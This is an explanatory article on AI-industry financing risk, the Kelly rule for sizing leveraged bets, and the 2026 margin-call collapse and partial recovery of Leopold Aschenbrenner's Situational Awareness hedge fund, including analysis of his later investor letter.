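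In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the industry was more likely to spread to others. It also considered share prices stretched on some measures, even after the autumn's falls, and dependent on AI producing the profits investors expect. The Bank was concerned that lenders and investors can't easily see how much they would lose if one large developer stopped paying, though it did not predict a crash.

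The companies had answered similar criticism before the Bank published its report. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase its sales. Amodei defended the deals at the December conference, though he said Anthropic had made them on a smaller scale than some others. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $10 billion a year over five years, and a young company can't pay for it until customers arrive. A supplier can put up money at the start, and the developer can pay its share as revenue grows. Amodei saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but thought a developer could overextend itself by taking on such deals until it needed $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

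This defence is reasonable for a single deal. A supplier that knows the industry may be better able than a bank to judge whether a developer will succeed, and it shares the loss if the developer fails. But the Bank's warning concerns many deals that all depend on the same forecast. If demand for AI arrives a year late, developers will need more money just as their suppliers' sales and the value of their investments are falling, which will make the suppliers less able to provide it.

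## Deciding how much to stake and whether to borrow

A developer that orders too much computing can go bankrupt before the demand it forecast arrives. Investors who borrow to buy AI shares run the same risk. If prices fall, lenders can make them sell, even if the shares later rise as far as the investors expected. Investors can therefore be right about AI, and even about which companies will gain from it, and still lose everything by staking too much.

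### The Kelly rule

The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes an investor's money grow fastest in the long run. John Kelly published it in 1956 while working at Bell Labs. For a bet that loses the whole stake if it fails, the best share of one's money to stake is

f = p − (1 − p) / b

Here p is the probability of winning, b is the profit per dollar staked, and f is the fraction of the investor's money to stake. An investor with a 12% chance of getting back ten times the stake has b = 9, so f = 0.12 − 0.88/9, or about 2.2%. The bet returns $1.20 per dollar on average, but the rule limits the stake to about $2 of every $100 the investor has.

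Shares can rise or fall by any amount, so they need a different version:

f = (μ − r) / σ²

Now f is the investor's exposure to the shares divided by their own money. If f is above one, the investor has to borrow. μ is the expected yearly return, r is the interest rate, and σ is the *volatility*, the standard deviation of yearly returns. The difference μ − r is the expected excess return, or the investor's edge.

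This version comes from a formula for the long-run growth of the investor's money:

growth = r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2

The last term is the growth lost to volatility. An investor who gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but $100 has become $75. Doubling the exposure doubles the expected reward but quadruples the lost growth, so beyond some point more exposure lowers growth. The Kelly rule gives the exposure at which growth is highest.

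If AI shares have an expected excess return of 20% a year and a volatility of 50%, the best exposure is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 times the investor's own money. Even with an edge this large, that leaves a fifth of the money in cash. The table assumes an interest rate of zero, and its third column shows the median result.

| Exposure | Long-run growth per year | Typical value of $100 after five years | Average value of $100 after five years |
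|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | $135 | $149 |
| 0.8 | 8% | $149 | $223 |
| 1.6 | 0% | $100 | $495 |
| 2 | −10% | $61 | $739 |
| 4 | −120% | $0.25 | $5,460 |

The −120% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to losing about 70% of the remaining money every year. The average is enormous because a few lucky investors become extremely rich, while nearly everyone else loses almost everything. With this volatility, an exposure of 4 would be the best choice only if the expected excess return were 100% a year.

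The formula assumes that the investor continually buys and sells to keep the exposure constant. Someone who buys $400 of shares with $100 of their own money and then waits loses the whole $100 if the shares fall by 25%. With an interest rate of 4%, the shares in the example have an expected return of 24% a year, but there is still about an even chance that they will be 25% below the purchase price at some point in the first year.

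### Why an overstated edge is so costly

Nobody knows the true edge. If an investor's estimate is k times the true figure, the Kelly rule produces k(2 − k) times the best possible growth above the interest rate. An investor who estimates half the true edge still gets 75% of that growth. One who estimates double the true edge gets no growth above the interest rate, and at triple the true edge, growth in the example is −24% a year. Overestimating the edge can reduce growth without limit, while underestimating it loses only some of the growth above the interest rate.

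Underestimating volatility has a similar effect. Because the rule divides by volatility squared, someone who estimates volatility at 35% when it is really 50% will take about twice the best exposure.

People who are confident about AI can overstate their edge by ignoring the chance that the market has already priced in AI progress. Suppose a share will earn 40% a year above the interest rate if the market has overlooked this progress and nothing extra if it hasn't, and each is equally likely. The edge is 20%, and the best exposure is 0.8 times the investor's wealth. An investor who considers only the first possibility will choose 1.6 times and give up all the expected growth above the interest rate.

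A common precaution is to stake half of what the rule recommends. In the table, this gives three-quarters of the growth with half the volatility. In the same model, it also reduces the chance that an investor's money will at some point fall to half its starting value from 50% to 12.5%.

### Margin calls and forced sales

Leverage rises when prices fall. An investor with $100 who borrows $300 to buy $400 of shares has a leverage of 4. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $360, the investor's own money is down to $60, and leverage has risen to 6. To bring it back to 4, the investor has to sell $120 of shares, a third of the remaining holding. If the lender requires the investor's own money to be at least 20% of the value of the shares, a margin call comes after a fall of only 6.25%.

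A large fund that sells that much can lower the price of the shares it still owns. If the $120 sale lowers their price by another 5%, the fund has $228 of shares and $48 of its own money, and must sell $36 more to return to a leverage of 4. Traders who know what the fund owns can make this worse by selling the same shares short before the forced sale.

Prices may recover as soon as the forced selling ends, since the companies may not have changed. An investor who hasn't borrowed can wait for that recovery, but one who sold shares to meet a margin call no longer owns them.

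### Situational Awareness before July 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund went through all of this in 2026. He founded Situational Awareness in San Francisco in September 2024, according to kiankyars (2026), a few months after publishing the essay of the same name. He had no professional investing experience. The essay's technical forecasts have mostly been accurate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought the essay made a case that the world had not come close to "pricing in" AI.

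The first backers of Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). Aschenbrenner also put almost all of his own wealth into the fund.

The fund expected electricity and computing power to limit AI more than algorithms would, and their suppliers to gain most as a result. By October 2025 it owned shares in chip companies such as Intel and Broadcom and in the power producers Vistra and Constellation Energy. It was also investing in bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the electricity and buildings that AI data centres need. Filings from February 2026 showed about $5.5 billion in nearly 30 American holdings, up from about $1.5 billion under management the previous autumn.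 The largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also owned shares in the cloud company CoreWeave and had bought a stake in Anthropic in early 2025.

The fund also sold software companies short, including Salesforce and Intuit, because Aschenbrenner expected AI models to destroy their business, according to The Free Press. A short position can protect a fund if it gains when the fund's other holdings lose. These positions were unlikely to do that, because both sides of the portfolio depended on investors being enthusiastic about AI. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) says the two bets "pointed the same way".

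Suppose a fund with $100 buys $200 of chip shares and sells short $100 of software shares. If chips fall 30% and software rises 30%, the fund loses $60 on the chips and $30 on the software, or 90% of its money. If it had instead sold short $100 of other chip shares that also fell 30%, it would have lost $30. A common measure of risk is the value of the shares a fund owns minus the value of those it has sold short. This is $100 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the first position is riskier.

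Correlation accounts for it. If a fund buys one share and sells another short in equal amounts, and each has volatility σ, the volatility of the pair is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two shares. With σ at 50%, the pair has a volatility of 32% if the correlation is 0.8, and 87% if the correlation is −0.5. In the second case, the short position makes the portfolio much riskier than the shares alone.

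For a time the fund held something closer to real protection. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) values the holdings in the fund's 31 March filing at $13.68 billion, including $8.46 billion of put options on chip shares. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. Chip shares rose strongly after March, which probably made these options worth less. The size of the loss in July suggests the fund had little such protection left by then.

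### The margin calls and the sale to Citadel

In late July, traders began to worry that companies were spending heavily on AI infrastructure without clear returns. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), and the memory makers SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by 30%. The software shares that Aschenbrenner had sold short rose by about as much, The Free Press reports, so the fund lost money on both its holdings and its short positions.

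The fund had also borrowed heavily. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that its leverage was three to four times and that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. These figures are inconsistent, because borrowing that much would make the leverage four to five times.

Neither figure can describe the whole fund throughout July. With a leverage of 4, a 30% fall costs 120% of the investor's own money. The fund lost 67% that month, about 2.2 times the fall in its main shares, even before counting the losses on software. The reported leverage probably applied to its listed shares, while its private stakes held their value. Even an exposure of 2.2 is well above the 1.6 at which growth stops in the Kelly example.

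Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan asked for collateral that the fund could not provide, according to AI World. Semafor compares the case with Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after making concentrated bets with borrowed money. Lenders that moved slowly lost heavily. Those losses began the downfall of Credit Suisse, and some banks then tightened their limits.

The fund's fame also hurt it. Investors had studied its public filings to copy its purchases, so they knew what it would have to sell. The Wall Street Journal reported that rival traders worked out its positions and sold those shares short. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility but also blamed short sellers, and compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison is fair in one respect, because everyone who expected a forced sale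 had a reason to sell first. But Aschenbrenner had chosen to borrow against volatile shares, which gave lenders the power to force a sale.

On Wednesday 29 July, to raise cash, the fund agreed to sell $3.5 billion of shares in Anthropic, one of its private holdings, to a group led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia. It backed out on Thursday morning, according to 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* (2026). By then it had instead sold most of its public portfolio to Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel, after talks that ran well past midnight. 张 puts the portfolio at about $16 billion and says the deal took less than 36 hours.

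Citadel paid over 10% less than market value, so the discount alone cost the fund at least about $1.6 billion. After repaying its lenders, the fund had about $10 billion left, including the Anthropic stake.

Prices rose once traders knew that the fund would no longer have to sell. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributes much of this rally to the removal of a forced seller. The shares that the fund had sold gained 15% to 29%, according to 虎嗅's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026). The fund therefore missed a gain of roughly $2 billion to $5 billion on $16 billion of shares. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* reports that Citadel's flagship fund rose 5.9% in one of its best months in years.

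The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in Situational Awareness, lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes part of the loss to Situational Awareness and bad bets on Asian shares. Jane Street had earned more than $40 billion from trading that year, so it could absorb a loss larger than everything Situational Awareness had left.

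In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, subpoenaed large banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry does not mean anyone did anything wrong. The fund said it would cooperate fully.

### What investors gained and lost

Investors who held the fund throughout 2026 were still well ahead at the end of September. The Free Press cites the Wall Street Journal for the May figure, SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) cites an investor letter for the June figure, and Hedgeweek gives the September figure.

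| End of month | Return since the start of 2026 | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| May | about +270% | $370 |
| June | +439% | $539 |
| July | about +80% | $178 |
| September | +88.5% | $189 |

The fund gained about 46% in June alone, a sign of how much risk it was taking just before the fall. It then lost 65% in the third quarter, which would reduce $539 to about $189. It would have to gain 186% to return to $539.

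Each investor's result depended on when they joined. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the fund had gained 1,000% since opening. If that figure runs to the end of May, $100 invested at the start had become about $560 by September 2026. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had about $35. Jane Street said that its stake was flat for the year after July, even though the fund was up about 80%. Jane Street may have added money after the fund had risen.

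Press reports disagree about the size of the loss in dollars. The Free Press puts it at about $35 billion, the difference between a peak of $45 billion in assets, reported by CNBC, and the remaining $10 billion. But if nobody withdrew money, a fund that lost 67% and has $10 billion left started with about $30 billion and lost about $20 billion. *“AI股神”致信投资者* (张, 2026) reports that many early investors could not withdraw money until September at the earliest. The $45 billion may therefore include borrowed money.

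Another misleading number is the drop in holdings shown in the fund's 13F filings, the quarterly disclosures that large investors make to the SEC. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (腾讯科技, 2026) reports that these holdings fell about 92% between June and September, to $1.58 billion. Most of the drop came from selling shares to Citadel and repaying debt, not from investment losses.

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and $200 of loans, and holds $300 of American shares. The shares fall 10%, to $270. The fund then sells $246 of them, repays the $200 and keeps $46 in cash. Its 13F holdings have fallen 92%, from $300 to $24, but the fund has lost 30% of its own money and still has $70.

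A 13F filing also leaves out cash, private stakes and shares listed abroad. Situational Awareness's September filing therefore did not include Anthropic, which was still private, or SK Hynix, which is listed in South Korea. The total in the March filing was also misleading because it added bets against chip companies to purchases of other companies' shares. Filings also count an option at the value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the fund paid for it.

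The return to September is too old to show whether the fund's investors were still ahead for the year in December. AI shares began to fall in October, and Hedgeweek has reported that the fund rebuilt its AI holdings before then, so it probably lost money again. But its Anthropic stake gained value in November. If the $3.5 billion price in July was based on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from May, those shares were worth about $5 billion at the listing price.

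### The letter of 24 November

Aschenbrenner explained the loss and his new forecasts in a 167-page letter to investors, which soon leaked. He expects superintelligence in 2028. Before then, he expects Anthropic's Claude to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027, 凤凰网 reports. He expects AIs that are better researchers than any human by the end of 2027. In the fund's model, progress in 2027 is two to six times that in 2024, with a median of about three, according to 腾讯科技.

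The letter's evidence is weaker than its dates suggest. Aschenbrenner calls the curve behind the forecast for Claude a hypothesis, not a fit to data. He says Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, but the amount of code can grow much faster than its value. He also relies on METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic has accelerated, so the letter is not independent evidence for that estimate.

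He argues that Wall Street is making the reckless bet, because share prices imply only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed profit margin, as does the growth rate implied by Anthropic's listing price.

The fund's main bets are on Anthropic, memory chips and computing power rented at short notice. Aschenbrenner compares the leading AI developers to jet engine makers, which can charge high prices because few companies can do what they do. His other holdings include SK Hynix, SanDisk, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, Bloom Energy and the data centre company Fluidstack.

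*巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言* (小小, 2026) reports that he expects more than 400 S&P 500 companies, along with Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, to lose most of their value. But the fund has suspended short selling, so for now it can only avoid those shares and can't profit directly from the forecasts. If so many large companies did collapse, frightened investors might also sell the shares the fund owns, at least for a time.

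According to Dina, the fund's new rules on risk mean it has stopped borrowing, is not accepting new money for now, and is hiring an experienced chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner summed up the aim as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He expects to sell short again one day, and possibly to borrow again at lower levels. This is less strict than his position in July, when, according to 张, he promised to stop borrowing from banks to enlarge the fund's bets and called this an unshakeable principle.

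### Bad luck, too much debt or a bad portfolio

Aschenbrenner says the forecast was sound and the leverage was the mistake. 虎嗅 reports that the finance professor Aswath Damodaran came to a similar conclusion in August. Damodaran thought conviction had made the positions too large, but he did not fault the bet on AI itself. Elon Musk agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would far surpass people, but said the timing of investments was extremely important.

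The rebound supports this account. An investor who had bought similar shares without borrowing would have lost about 30% in July. After the shares rose 15% to 29%, $100 invested at the end of June would have been worth about $80 to $90, while $100 in the fund at the end of June was worth $33 a month later. But the same investor would probably not have gained 439% by June. Whether they would have finished September with more than the fund's $189 depends on what the fund held and when.

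Critics object to more than the fund's debt. The Free Press called the fund "the opposite of a hedge" after describing its enormous debt, concentrated holdings and short positions. It also quotes Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joking that "You never go full Kelly". The Free Press explains going full Kelly as seeking the highest possible return without regard for risk, but the Kelly rule itself limits risk. In the example with 50% volatility, an exposure of 4 is five times the full Kelly exposure.

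The criticism about concentration still has merit, though the fund has stopped borrowing. If a portfolio of a few AI companies has a volatility of 80%, an excess return of 20% justifies investing only 31% of one's money in it. Investing all of it gives long-run growth 12 percentage points a year below the interest rate. The new rules remove the danger that nearly destroyed the fund in July, because banks can't make margin calls on a fund without loans, but it could still slowly lose most of its value if the forecasts are wrong. After Anthropic's listing, about 70% of the fund was in public companies and 30% in private ones, but this split is a poor measure of diversification because the listing itself moved Anthropic from the private group to the public one.

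The charge of luck is harder to settle. In 2025, Fortune reported that several of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues at OpenAI considered him a lucky novice. A short record can't easily show otherwise. If an investor's true edge is 20% a year and the volatility is 50%, the average return has to cover

(2 × 0.50 / 0.20)² = 25 years

before it stands two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Leverage doesn't shorten the wait, because it increases the edge and the volatility in the same proportion. A larger edge would show sooner, but the fund made most of its gains from one theme during a boom in which many AI shares rose. To separate skill from the boom, one would have to compare its returns with those of an ordinary AI share index held with the same leverage. Its 13F filings aren't enough for that, since they omit its borrowing and most of its short positions.
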